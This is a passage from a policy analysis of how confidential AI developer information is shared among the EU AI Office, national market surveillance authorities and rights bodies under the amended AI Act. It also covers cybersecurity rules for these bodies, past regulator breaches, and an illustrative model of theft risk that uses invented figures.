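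The Office decides what is relevant, which limits how much confidential information about a model it shares. An authority that asks for everything about a model might receive only two pages on how the developer tested it for discrimination. The procedure comes from Regulation 2019/1020, under which national authorities request information from each other. That regulation lets the recipient refuse a request if the applicant has not shown a need for the information. It also routes requests and replies through a shared EU database for product checks, so information about a frontier model might pass through a system designed for reports on unsafe products such as toys and chargers.

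### What moved to the AI Office in 2026

The original Act already let the AI Office monitor a system whose provider had also built the underlying model, but it did not clearly exclude national authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended, the Office is now "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both
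- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which means one that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act because at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI systems for critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and systems related to regulated products such as medical devices. They also remain responsible for systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions, so read literally, this condition would cancel the exception for police and border systems. The legislators presumably meant it to apply only to financial institutions.

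The second group has no exceptions. LinkedIn is a designated platform, so a tool inside LinkedIn that ranks job applicants falls under the AI Office regardless of who built the model.

The Office's exclusive power covers providers, and deployers only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. If a Spanish supermarket chain uses an American developer's own hiring tool, the Office supervises the developer, while a Spanish authority supervises the chain and can examine the chain's records of how it used the tool.

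A large developer that sells its own systems across the EU now deals mainly with one supervisor, the AI Office, instead of potentially dozens. The Office can demand the same documentation, data and source code that a national authority can, and it can inspect the company's premises in the EU. The gain in confidentiality depends on what the Office sends to national authorities.

### What the AI Office sends back

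Several of the new rules favour the market surveillance authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is located (the "home authority").

Article 75a(3) requires the AI Office to send the home authority a copy of any request for information about a system the Office supervises, but the home authority does not automatically get the reply. The request alone could still be sensitive, because it must state its purpose and specify what the Office wants. For example, a thief who read a request asking why a safeguard failed on certain dates would learn that the safeguard can fail.

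This rule does not apply to requests about models under Article 91, which nobody has to copy to a national authority. Unlike Article 91, Article 75a also lets the Office choose between a voluntary "simple request" and a binding decision. A developer that provides both a model and a chatbot could receive requests under both articles. The Office should send these requests in separate letters, because the home authority could otherwise receive the questions about the model along with those about the chatbot.

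Providers of high-risk systems that the Office supervises must now report serious incidents to the Office, which promptly passes "the relevant information" to the home authority. If a system from a company based in Ireland injured someone in Poland, the Irish authority would get this information automatically, but the article does not require the Office to inform the Polish one. For all other high-risk systems, the authority where the incident happened gets the report. This difference is hard to justify, because the Polish authority has to deal with the victim.

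Article 75a(7) is probably the widest channel. The Office may appoint outside experts and auditors, or borrow staff from national authorities, to help monitor the systems it supervises. It must share the information they obtain with "the relevant competent authorities of the Member States". An authority does not have to request this information or show that it needs it. The article does not define "relevant" or exclude trade secrets. If auditors examined the source code of a system sold in all 27 member states, a broad reading could require the Office to share their findings with authorities in every one.

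A narrower reading of Article 75a(7) seems better. The confidentiality duty in Article 78 still applies, and the Office could reasonably treat an authority as relevant only if it needs the findings for one of its tasks. But a national authority could argue that the European Union deliberately left an express limit on disclosure out of Article 75a(7), since it included one elsewhere in the same amendment. When a national authority asks the Office to investigate a company, the Office must decide within four months whether to act, and must report major developments "without disclosing any confidential information".

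The Office must tell the home authority before it inspects a company. This notice is sensitive because a leak would let the company hide evidence. The Office may also ask a national authority to carry out the inspection on its behalf. In that case, the national inspectors hold the company's documents before the Office does.

According to the preamble to the amendment, Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may use information gathered under the AI Act, and vice versa, only if the company agrees. No similar consent rule applies to sharing with national authorities.

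### Access for fundamental-rights bodies

Equality bodies, data protection authorities, ombudsmen and other bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law can get information through Article 77. Until July 2026, they could request documentation directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if it does not already have it.

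This change increases the number of bodies that hold a company's file. An equality body that might once have received the file directly from the company now receives it from an authority, which is likely to keep a copy. However, the authority can check whether the equality body needs the whole file. Rights bodies can still approach companies directly if another law allows it.

The amendment also widened what these authorities can request. Previously, they could request documentation concerning the high-risk uses in Annex III. They can now request "any information or documentation" created or maintained under the Act, whether or not it concerns those uses. It must also be in machine-readable form, which makes it easier to search and copy.

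The requesting body must need the information to do its job. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were violated, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system. The test results also need to be protected.

### How many authorities there are

Nobody has a reliable total, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both kinds of national competent authority, 12 that had partly done so and six that had designated none. Germany has since designated both. Its law took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), and the telecoms and energy regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was immediately taking on a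 central role.

Denmark's place among the nine is uncertain. The Institute included it because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The law may cover only some of the Act's rules.

A country with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) found only eight countries on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. It had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although the Future of Life Institute reported that all four had designated an authority.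 These gaps matter for confidentiality because the AI Office needs to know which national authority is entitled to receive a sensitive document.

Counts of the authorities vary widely. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 72 bodies in the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, of which 41 were market surveillance authorities. The count of 41 looks too low, since Ireland alone has 15. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, seems to count every product-safety authority. That figure has some legal basis, because these authorities are responsible by default for the AI in the products they check, but most will probably never see a sensitive AI file.

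A rough estimate falls between the two. Ireland has 15 authorities, a Dutch draft law lists ten, and a Latvian government report suggested 12 to 14, for a total of about 38. If the other 24 countries average two or three each, the EU will have between 85 and 110 market surveillance authorities that do substantial work on AI.

Fundamental-rights bodies are more numerous. The Future of Life Institute's figures for each country add up to 213, ranging from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Some of these bodies, especially data protection authorities, are also market surveillance authorities, so the two totals overlap.

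Three countries show how different the arrangements can be:

- Cyprus gave everything to its Commissioner of Communications, who approves assessment bodies, checks systems and serves as the contact point.
- Ireland spread the work over 15 existing regulators. Euronews (2025) reported that the government presented this as proof that the country was ready to enforce the Act. A new National AI Office was due to take over coordination from the enterprise minister by August 2026.
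- Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency to check systems and act as contact point, and a separate digital agency to approve assessment bodies.

In Cyprus, one office could hold every national file. In Ireland, different regulators would hold the files on a bank's system and a medical device, so a thief who broke into one regulator would not get both. Italy's agency should know how to protect documents, but it also has a professional interest in the software flaws they describe. Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority, which raises the same problem as the SEP case, because the people who read a foreign company's secrets may also be responsible for helping its local competitors.

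### Does information concentrate in a few countries?

Under the rules on home authorities, Irish authorities could receive a large share of the AI Office's material. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all run major European operations from Ireland. If their Irish subsidiaries also represent them under the AI Act, Irish authorities will receive copies of most requests about their systems, the related incident reports and advance notice of inspections. Mistral's home authority would be in France, and Amazon's probably in Luxembourg.

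How providers' representatives are distributed across member states is not yet known. The Act does not create a public list of model providers' representatives. The EU's database of high-risk systems should eventually name the representatives of those systems' providers, but it will not fill up until the high-risk rules apply. A company without a European office can also choose where its representative is located, which determines its home authority. It might prefer a country whose regulator protects documents well, or one whose regulator is too small to request much information.

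The amendment also refers to "the market surveillance authority" of the home country, in the singular. Ireland has 15 such authorities, and Article 75a does not specify which should receive a copy. Sending everything to the contact point would be simple, but that office might then forward each letter to the regulator that understands the subject.

Other information will be spread across more authorities. Ordinary incident reports go to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred, and any market surveillance authority in the EU can request model information under Article 75(3). So while Ireland may receive the most information about large American developers' systems, files on hiring tools, school software and medical devices will accumulate with whichever authorities investigate those products.

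### Who can end up with what

The table lists the public bodies that may hold each kind of information. It leaves out the scientific panel and other outside experts.

| Information | First public holder | Possible later holders | Legal condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system's documentation and data | National market surveillance authority | Fundamental-rights bodies; other national authorities | Necessary for the authority's tasks (Article 74(12)); later holders must also need it |
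| High-risk system's source code | National market surveillance authority | The same bodies, in principle | Code is necessary and other methods have failed (Article 74(13)) |
| Incident report on most high-risk systems | Authority where the incident happened | Commission; fundamental-rights bodies | Automatic (Article 73); rights bodies only if rights were breached |
| Incident report on a high-risk system under the AI Office | AI Office | Home authority; fundamental-rights bodies | Automatic, but only "relevant information" (Article 75(1a)) |
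| AI Office's request about a system | AI Office | Home authority | Automatic copy of the request, not the reply (Article 75a(3)) |
| Findings of experts monitoring a system | AI Office | "Relevant" national authorities | Automatic (Article 75a(7)) |
| Model's technical documentation | AI Office, or a national authority that asks the provider | Authority investigating a high-risk system; then fundamental-rights bodies | On request (Article 53(1)(a)); onward if relevant to an unfinished investigation (Article 75(3)) |
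| Reply to an Article 91 request about a model | AI Office | Authority investigating a high-risk system; then fundamental-rights bodies | Onward if relevant to an unfinished investigation (Article 75(3)) |
| Incident report on a model with systemic risk | AI Office | National authorities | "As appropriate" (Article 55) |

### The hiring tool from Lyon

Suppose that in early 2028 the firm in Lyon launches a new version of its hiring tool, which still uses a language model from an American developer. A rejected applicant complains that the tool ranks older women too low. France's draft law, as it stood in June 2026, would have several existing regulators share the supervision of AI. One of these regulators takes the case.

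The authority asks the firm for its technical documentation and test data, which include real applications. It then submits pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age and sex. The older women do get lower scores, but the authority can't tell why from the documents. It has now tried the less intrusive methods, so it can justify requesting the source code. The code is short. It sends each application to the American model with a set of instructions and sorts the applicants by the scores the model returns.

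The cause could therefore be in the model, but the firm knows little about how the developer trained it. The authority writes to the developer's representative in Dublin, who replies that the AI Office is responsible for models. The authority has now made a fair attempt to get the information itself, so it sends the Office a request under Article 75(3).

The Office has the developer's technical documentation but no detailed results on age discrimination, so it demands them under Article 91. The developer supplies them but objects to the Office sending the full report to France. The Office sends only the results on age and sex and a description of how the developer filtered its training data. It leaves out the model's architecture, the computing power used and anything about security, because none of that would help explain the scores. If the developer still objects, the Office has to follow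 the AKZO procedure and may miss its 30-day deadline.

A French equality body is helping the same applicant and asks the authority for its file under Article 77. The file now includes the developer's test results, which the words "any information or documentation" seem to cover. Information about the American model could therefore reach a third public body, and Article 77 does not require anyone to tell the developer. The authority could withhold the test results if the equality body can do its job without them, but in a discrimination case they may be the most useful part of the file.

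If the authority finds that the tool breaks the rules and the firm does not fix it, the authority restricts the tool and sends the other member states the details that Article 79 requires. By then, the authority has the source code, it and the equality body may have the applicants' data, the AI Office has the full test report, and the other 26 governments know how the tool fails.

If the American developer had built the tool itself, the AI Office would have collected the documents, data and code, and the Irish authority would have received copies of the Office's requests. The French authority could have asked the Office to investigate and received progress reports without confidential details. It could still have questioned the French employers who used the tool, but it would have had no right of its own to demand the code.

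## How secure are the bodies that hold the information?

At the end of the Lyon example, the AI Office, a French market surveillance authority and a French equality body may all hold test results from the same American developer. Article 78 imposes a duty of "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, but what this requires of each body depends on other laws, which cover the AI Office in some detail and may barely cover the equality body.

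### The rules for the AI Office

As part of the Commission, the AI Office comes under the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841* (2023), which sets cybersecurity duties for all EU institutions and agencies. It entered into force on 7 January 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841*, and gave each institution about two years to complete four steps:

- a framework for managing cyber risk, by 8 April 2025
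- an assessment of how mature its defences are, by 8 July 2025 and then at least every two years
- security measures, by 8 September 2025
- a cybersecurity plan, by 8 January 2026.

The measures must cover areas such as access control, encryption and the security of suppliers. The regulation lets each institution decide how strong each measure must be in light of its own risks, so an institution can comply and still be easy to break into. In 2025 many institutions were still at an early stage of this work. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service that the EU institutions share, was helping them develop their frameworks and assess their risks, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

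An institution that suffers a significant incident must send CERT-EU an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. A board made up mainly of the institutions' representatives monitors compliance. It cannot impose fines, but in a serious case it can advise member states and other institutions to temporarily stop sending data to the offender. If they did this to the AI Office, it would lose much of its contact with national authorities.

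The European Commission also has its own security rules, set out in *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* (2015), which cover people, buildings, information and computer systems. The category "sensitive non-classified information" includes anything covered by professional secrecy, and therefore most of what AI developers send to the AI Office. Only people who need such a document for their work may see it. Where necessary, officials must mark the document and attach handling instructions.

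*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) is much stricter, but it applies only to classified information, which has four levels, from RESTRICTED to TOP SECRET. From the second level (CONFIDENTIAL) upwards, readers need a security clearance, and staff must register each document before distributing it and again on receiving it. Regulation 2023/2841 leaves systems that handle classified information almost entirely to these rules.

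Officials classify information by the harm its disclosure could do to the EU or its member states. Harm to a company does not count by itself, so even a trade secret worth billions will normally remain unclassified. A detailed report on how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might well qualify. A description of how a developer protects its model weights is a harder case. A leak would harm the developer first, but a hostile government could also use the description to steal a frontier model and then harm member states, so the AI Office could reasonably classify the most detailed descriptions.

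These two decisions bind only the Commission. In 2022 it proposed common information security rules for all EU institutions, with "sensitive non-classified" as one of three levels of unclassified information (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*). When the legislators adopted Regulation 2023/2841 the following year, they still referred in its preamble to the "absence of information security rules common to Union entities".

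### The rules for national authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national competent authorities to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity" and to have staff who understand cybersecurity. Every two years, member states must tell the Commission whether their authorities have enough money and people. The article sets no technical standard, so it does not clarify what "adequate" means in Article 78. It also does not apply to equality bodies and other fundamental-rights authorities unless they are national competent authorities too.

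The NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, sets more detailed duties. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)823* lists the directive's main elements, including national strategies, risk management and incident reporting. Public administration is one of the sectors the directive covers, but with many exceptions.

| Kind of body | Does NIS2 apply? | Possible holder of AI Act information |
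|---|---|---|
| Central government body | Yes, whatever its size, if it meets the directive's definition | National telecoms regulator |
| Regional body | Only if a risk assessment finds that disrupting its services could have a significant impact | Product-safety office of a German state |
| Local body | Only if the member state chooses | City inspectorate |
| Central bank | No | Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises financial firms |
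| Parliament or court | No | Ombudsman's office, if national law treats it as part of parliament |
| Police, defence or national security body | No | Police force that uses a high-risk system |
| University | Only if the member state chooses | Employer of a scientific panel member |

To count as a public administration body, an organisation must meet all four conditions in the definition. One is the power to take decisions that affect people's or companies' rights in the cross-border movement of people, goods, services or capital. A market surveillance authority that can ban an AI system from sale clearly has this power, but an equality body that only advises victims and publishes studies may not.

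Suppose the French equality body is one of these. Regulation 2023/2841 and the Commission's decisions do not apply to it because it is not an EU institution. Article 70 does not apply because it is not a national competent authority, and NIS2 does not apply because it takes no binding decisions. EU data protection law would require it to secure the job applicants' personal data. The American developer's test results contain no personal data, so their protection would depend on Article 78 and whatever French law adds.

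Even where NIS2 applies, its effect depends on national law. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass the laws needed to implement it. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them, including France, Germany and Ireland, that they had not reported full implementation. Each country can also decide whether its public bodies face fines for breaches.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors published the most thorough public review of the EU institutions' cyber defences in 2022. *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* drew on a survey of 65 organisations and concluded that they were not prepared well enough for the threats they faced. Significant incidents had increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021. Only 29% required cybersecurity training for managers responsible for systems that held sensitive information. The auditors also warned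 that a weakness in one institution could expose others because their systems are closely connected.

The auditors recommended binding rules, and the Commission had proposed what became Regulation 2023/2841 a week before their review appeared. The European Parliament's *High common level of cybersecurity at the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies* (2023) records a vote of 557 to 0, with 27 abstentions. The audit describes the institutions before the new rules, so some of its criticisms may be out of date.

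CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) counted nine significant incidents at EU institutions in 2025, down from 15 in 2024. CERT-EU could not explain the fall and warned against reading it as a sign of fewer threats or better defences. Attackers got in through software flaws in seven of the nine cases, and through a service provider with access to an institution's internal systems in one other.

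According to the same report, espionage and efforts to gain a foothold for later attacks together made up 38% of the malicious activity that CERT-EU recorded, the largest share. When CERT-EU could link activity to a country, it was most often China, closely followed by Russia. An AI regulator's files are a natural target for such attackers, who have no reason to announce a theft or ask for a ransom.

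### Thefts from other regulators

The best-known theft of company secrets from an EU regulator happened at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2020, while it was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. The EMA announced the cyberattack that December. Pfizer and BioNTech said that the intruders had read documents from their vaccine submission on an EMA server, but that nobody had breached the companies' own systems in the attack. Moderna also learned that the intruders had seen some of its documents. The EMA traced the breach to a single computer application.

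According to the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* (2021), Russian hackers had access to the EMA's systems for more than a month. In January 2021 some of the stolen documents appeared online. The EMA reported that someone had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The agency brought in the police and kept its assessments on schedule, but published little about how it changed its defences.

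This case is the closest precedent for what AI developers fear. The attackers obtained the companies' secrets without breaching the companies themselves. The forgeries also point to a less obvious harm. A thief could edit a stolen model evaluation to make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the AI Office could not easily disprove the forgery without publishing the original.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, suffered a longer intrusion. In February 2025 it discovered that someone was using an administrator's account to read its staff's email. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading the email of about 100 officials since June 2023 and had obtained some 150,000 messages. These included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The OCC closed the compromised accounts and hired outside investigators,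 and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". There was no public sign that the intruders had reached the banks' own systems. JPMorgan Chase and BNY nevertheless cut back on sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg, so the breach also made supervision harder.

Thieves can profit quickly from stolen regulatory files. In 2016 hackers broke into the database where the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects company filings and took financial results that companies had not yet published. The SEC fixed the security flaw that year but realised only in August 2017 that the hackers might have traded on the information. In 2019 it brought charges over trades that had earned more than $4 million.

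Some breaches turn out to be minor. In March 2021 the European Banking Authority (EBA) took its email offline after attackers exploited newly disclosed flaws in Microsoft's email software, which organisations around the world were using. The EBA had noticed the intrusion within days of Microsoft's public warning about the flaws. At first it feared that the attackers had obtained personal data, but within two days it reported finding no sign that they had taken anything or got beyond the email servers. It soon restored the service with closer monitoring.

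The Dutch data protection authority suffered a similar breach in January 2026. Attackers used flaws in software for managing staff phones to obtain employees' names, work email addresses and phone numbers. Dutch officials reported no theft of case files. The Dutch government wants to make the authority one of its main AI supervisors.

### Three breaches at the Commission in 2026

The last deadline under Regulation 2023/2841 passed on 8 January 2026. On 30 January, the Commission detected an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. According to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026), the Commission contained the attack and cleaned the system within nine hours. The intruders may have obtained some contact details, but the Commission found no compromised devices. It promised to review the security of its systems.

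The breach in March was much larger. CERT-EU (2026) reports that attackers had tampered with a security tool the Commission used, and that a routine update delivered the compromised version. Through it, the attackers obtained a key to part of the Commission's cloud storage on 19 March. The Commission noticed unusual activity on 24 March and shut them out the next day. By then they had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the service that hosts EU websites. The data concerned up to 71 clients of that service, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 elsewhere in the EU institutions. A criminal group published the data on 28 March.

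The published data included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most were automatic notifications, but some could contain messages that members of the public had sent through the websites, which should worry a regulator that collects complaints online. The stolen key could also have opened other Commission accounts, although CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used it that way. The Commission reported that its internal systems were unaffected. It cancelled the stolen credentials, and CERT-EU advised all organisations to limit what such keys can open and to check their suppliers' updates more carefully.

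The third attack was still under investigation in late November. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It told the public only on 19 November, after Politico had reported the attack. The attackers used a publicly available AI tool. Payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days, Martin wrote in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026), and the Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution. Of the disrupted services, translation matters most for AI Act files, because officials may need a company's documents translated. No published account indicates that the attackers obtained any documents from the translation service.

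The first confirmed loss, which the Commission announced on 23 November, was the names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, a public training website. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reported that the full scale was still unknown and that a spokesman would not say whether the attack was under control. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind ongoing EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) described the attack as still under way after a month. The Commission has not publicly blamed anyone.

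The Commission told EU Academy users through a notice on the website instead of writing to each of them, Παναγιωτοπούλου reported in *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν* (2026). Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, warned staff in an internal note to expect more temporary outages while the Commission strengthened its systems.

The Commission has not said publicly how long the October attackers had access before it noticed them. That figure would be more informative for AI developers than the length of the payroll disruption, because an intruder who wants to read documents tries not to disrupt anything.

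### The developers' own record

Developers have also lost information, both to outsiders and to their own staff. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws, which Cathedral disputed.

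The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device could have captured plans and opinions that no regulator would receive.

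OpenAI had an earlier breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum and copied details of employees' discussions about the company's technology, *The New York Times* reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. The company told its employees about the breach, but not the public or the police.

In a more damaging case, Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. Google did not discover this until December 2023. In January 2026 an American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took documents about the equipment used to train models, but not the models themselves.

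Model weights have also leaked, and in the two best-known cases the leak came from someone the developer had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later they appeared on a public forum. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. The same could happen if an evaluator received a copy of a model. But Meta was sharing its weights with a large number of researchers, and neither company was guarding them as a developer now guards its most capable model. Thieves can also steal weights directly from a developer, as they did in 2022 when they took source code and image models from NovelAI, a small company that sold AI writing and image tools.

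### Are regulators less secure than developers?

The published cases are not enough to determine how secure these bodies are. They do show that thieves look for companies' secrets at regulators, and can steal them there without breaching the companies' own systems. Detection can take anywhere from hours to well over a year at both regulators and companies, so some thefts from the past few years probably have not yet come to light.

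Comparing regulators and developers by their number of cases would be misleading, because the two groups report them differently. EU institutions must report significant incidents to CERT-EU, which publishes totals and sometimes, as in March, a detailed account. A developer that loses only trade secrets may have no duty to tell the public. Journalists revealed that OpenAI had kept quiet about the 2023 breach, and other companies may have kept similar breaches secret. The public record therefore probably makes regulators look worse relative to developers than they are. Public bodies can stay silent too, as the Commission did for four weeks in October, arguing that publicity could weaken its defensive measures.

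Differences in size also make breach records hard to compare. The EU institutions employ about 40,000 people in Brussels alone, and a breach of a training website is weak evidence of how securely the AI Office's files are stored, if the Commission keeps the two well apart. A national authority with 20 employees gives an attacker fewer ways in, but it may have nobody watching its network at night. It might go ten years without a known breach because it was secure, because nobody attacked it, or because it never noticed a breach.

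A breach rate for AI regulators can't be calculated because no public source shows how many of them hold sensitive files, for how long, and how many have lost any. The nine incidents CERT-EU reported for 2025 do not help much, because several involved the same attacker and they cover every kind of EU institution. The confirmed losses at the Commission in 2026 were mostly contact details and website data. This could mean that the Commission protects sensitive files better, or only that investigators have so far found the losses that are easiest to detect.

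By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a theft of material gathered under the AI Act. This is only partly reassuring, because the AI Office has held such material for about 16 months, most national authorities have hardly begun to collect it, and the investigation into the October attack is still open. A theft might also stay secret. An authority that loses personal data may have to tell the people concerned, but Article 78 does not require it to tell a developer about the theft of its documents. The *Adams* case suggests that the Commission could be liable for failing to warn someone it knew to be in danger, but a developer would first have to find out about the theft.

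## Does spreading information across many bodies raise the risk of theft?

Spreading a developer's information across many bodies raises the risk of theft, but often by less than the number of bodies suggests. Every extra copy adds entry points for a thief, but how much the likelihood of theft and the expected loss grow depends on which bodies hold which information. Nobody knows the real breach rates, so the calculations in this section use invented figures to show which facts matter most.

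### Counting entry points

Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* summarises a proof that, for the same attacker, a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. The proof does not show that anyone will try these attacks, or that they will succeed. The model weighs each part of a system by dividing the damage an attacker could do through it by the effort this would take. By that measure, a well-guarded server that holds a description of how a developer protects its model weights could add a lot to the attack surface, while an unguarded mailbox that contains only published summaries adds nothing, because a thief could do no damage with them.

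A smaller attack surface is not always safer. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which removes entry points but can leave a computer less secure. Similarly, a system that logs who opens each file gives attackers one more thing to attack, but without it a regulator might never notice a theft. The survey also discusses counting only the entry points that attackers have used, and warns that attackers may use others later. That warning applies to national authorities, which have not yet held enough AI material to attract much interest from attackers.

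A thief can exploit even a body that holds no copy of a document. If a national authority has the right to ask for the document, a thief who controls one of its email accounts can ask for it in the authority's name.

### The chance of at least one theft

Let *p* be the chance that a thief steals a file from one holder in a given year. The chance that the holder keeps it safe is 1 − *p*. Suppose the holders are independent, meaning that a theft from one makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *N* holders keep the file safe is then 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. In every other case, at least one holder loses it:

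chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder has an independent 2% risk of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 4% with two holders and about 42% with 27, one for each member state.

| Number of full copies | Each holder's yearly risk is 1% | Each holder's yearly risk is 2% | Each holder's yearly risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
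| 27 | 24% | 42% | 75% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |

Multiplying 2% by 27 gives 0.54, the average number of thefts per year. This is higher than the 42% chance of at least one theft because some years would have two or more. For a single secret, the 42% is more informative, since the first theft usually causes most of the damage.

Keeping copies for longer raises the risk of theft in the same way as making more copies. Two copies kept for ten years have a 33% chance of at least one theft, compared with 18% for ten copies deleted after one year. An authority that is slow to delete a file can therefore increase the risk more than one that briefly shares it with another body.

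In practice, the risk of theft will differ between holders of a file. Suppose the yearly risk is 5% for the developer, 3% for the AI Office and 2% for one national authority. The chance that all three keep the file safe for a year is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 10%, roughly double the developer's risk alone.

### Shared software and suppliers

The formula assumes that breaches are independent, but many public bodies use the same software. The January 2026 breaches at the Commission and the Dutch data protection authority are a likely example. On 29 January, the software company Ivanti released fixes for two critical flaws in a product that organisations use to manage staff phones. The Commission and Valtori, which provides IT services to Finnish government agencies, each discovered a breach the next day. Only the Dutch named Ivanti's product,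 but Infosecurity Magazine's *European Governments Breached in Zero-Day Attacks Targeting Ivanti* reported that the timing suggested a link. In 2023, attackers used other flaws in the same product to hack 12 Norwegian government agencies, according to The Record's *EU, Dutch government announce hacks following Ivanti zero-days*.

The Commission already holds developers' documents. Under a draft law described by the law firm De Clercq, the Dutch authority would supervise AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The Finnish breach shows how much can depend on one supplier. It may have exposed the details of up to 50,000 government workers, nearly two-thirds of Finland's central government staff.

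Suppose that half of each authority's 2% annual risk comes from a product that all 27 use. Each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the product lets thieves into all 27 authorities, and each authority also faces a separate 1% risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year then falls from 42% to about 25%, but the chance that all 27 lose their files in the same year rises from practically zero to 1%.

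The harm from theft depends on what the bodies hold. If all 27 have the same document, losing every copy is not much worse than losing one, but if each holds a different file, losing all of them could be a disaster.

One theft can also lead to another, which raises the risk of theft again. A security expert told Infosecurity Magazine that the attackers might use the stolen contact details to write convincing fake emails. An official is more likely to trust a message that seems to come from a colleague at another authority.

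### Expected loss

Suppose that losing everything a frontier developer holds, including its model weights, would do 100 units of harm. Losing the AI Office's file on that developer might do 20, and losing a national authority's short extract might do 1. The yearly risks of theft are still 5% for the developer, 3% for the AI Office and 2% for each authority. The developer has the highest risk in this example because it is the most attractive target.

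| Holder | Yearly risk | Harm from a theft | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |
| AI Office | 3% | 20 | 0.6 |
| 27 national authorities | 2% each | 1 each | 0.54 |

Sharing information adds 1.14 to the developer's expected loss of 5.0, an increase of 23%. The authorities have a 42% chance of at least one theft, but they account for only 9% of the total expected loss.

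The result depends heavily on the inputs, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Change to the example | Expected loss that sharing adds | Increase over the developer's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 23% |
| Only three authorities receive an extract | 0.66 | 13% |
| Each authority's risk is 10% | 3.3 | 66% |
| AI Office also holds the weights (harm of 100) | 3.54 | 71% |
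| Every authority holds the AI Office's full file (harm of 20) | 11.4 | 228% |
| Developer's own risk is 1% | 1.14 | 114% |

The comparison depends most on what the authorities hold. If they hold only extracts, each would need a yearly risk of nearly 19% for their combined expected loss to match the developer's. If they hold full files, 13 authorities with a yearly risk of 2% each are enough to exceed it.

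The 228% is somewhat too high, because the full harm is counted again each time someone steals the same file. If only the first theft did harm, the authorities' expected loss would be 8.4 instead of 10.8, still well above the developer's 5.0. Shared software does not change the sums in the table, because expected losses add up the same way whether or not the thefts are independent.

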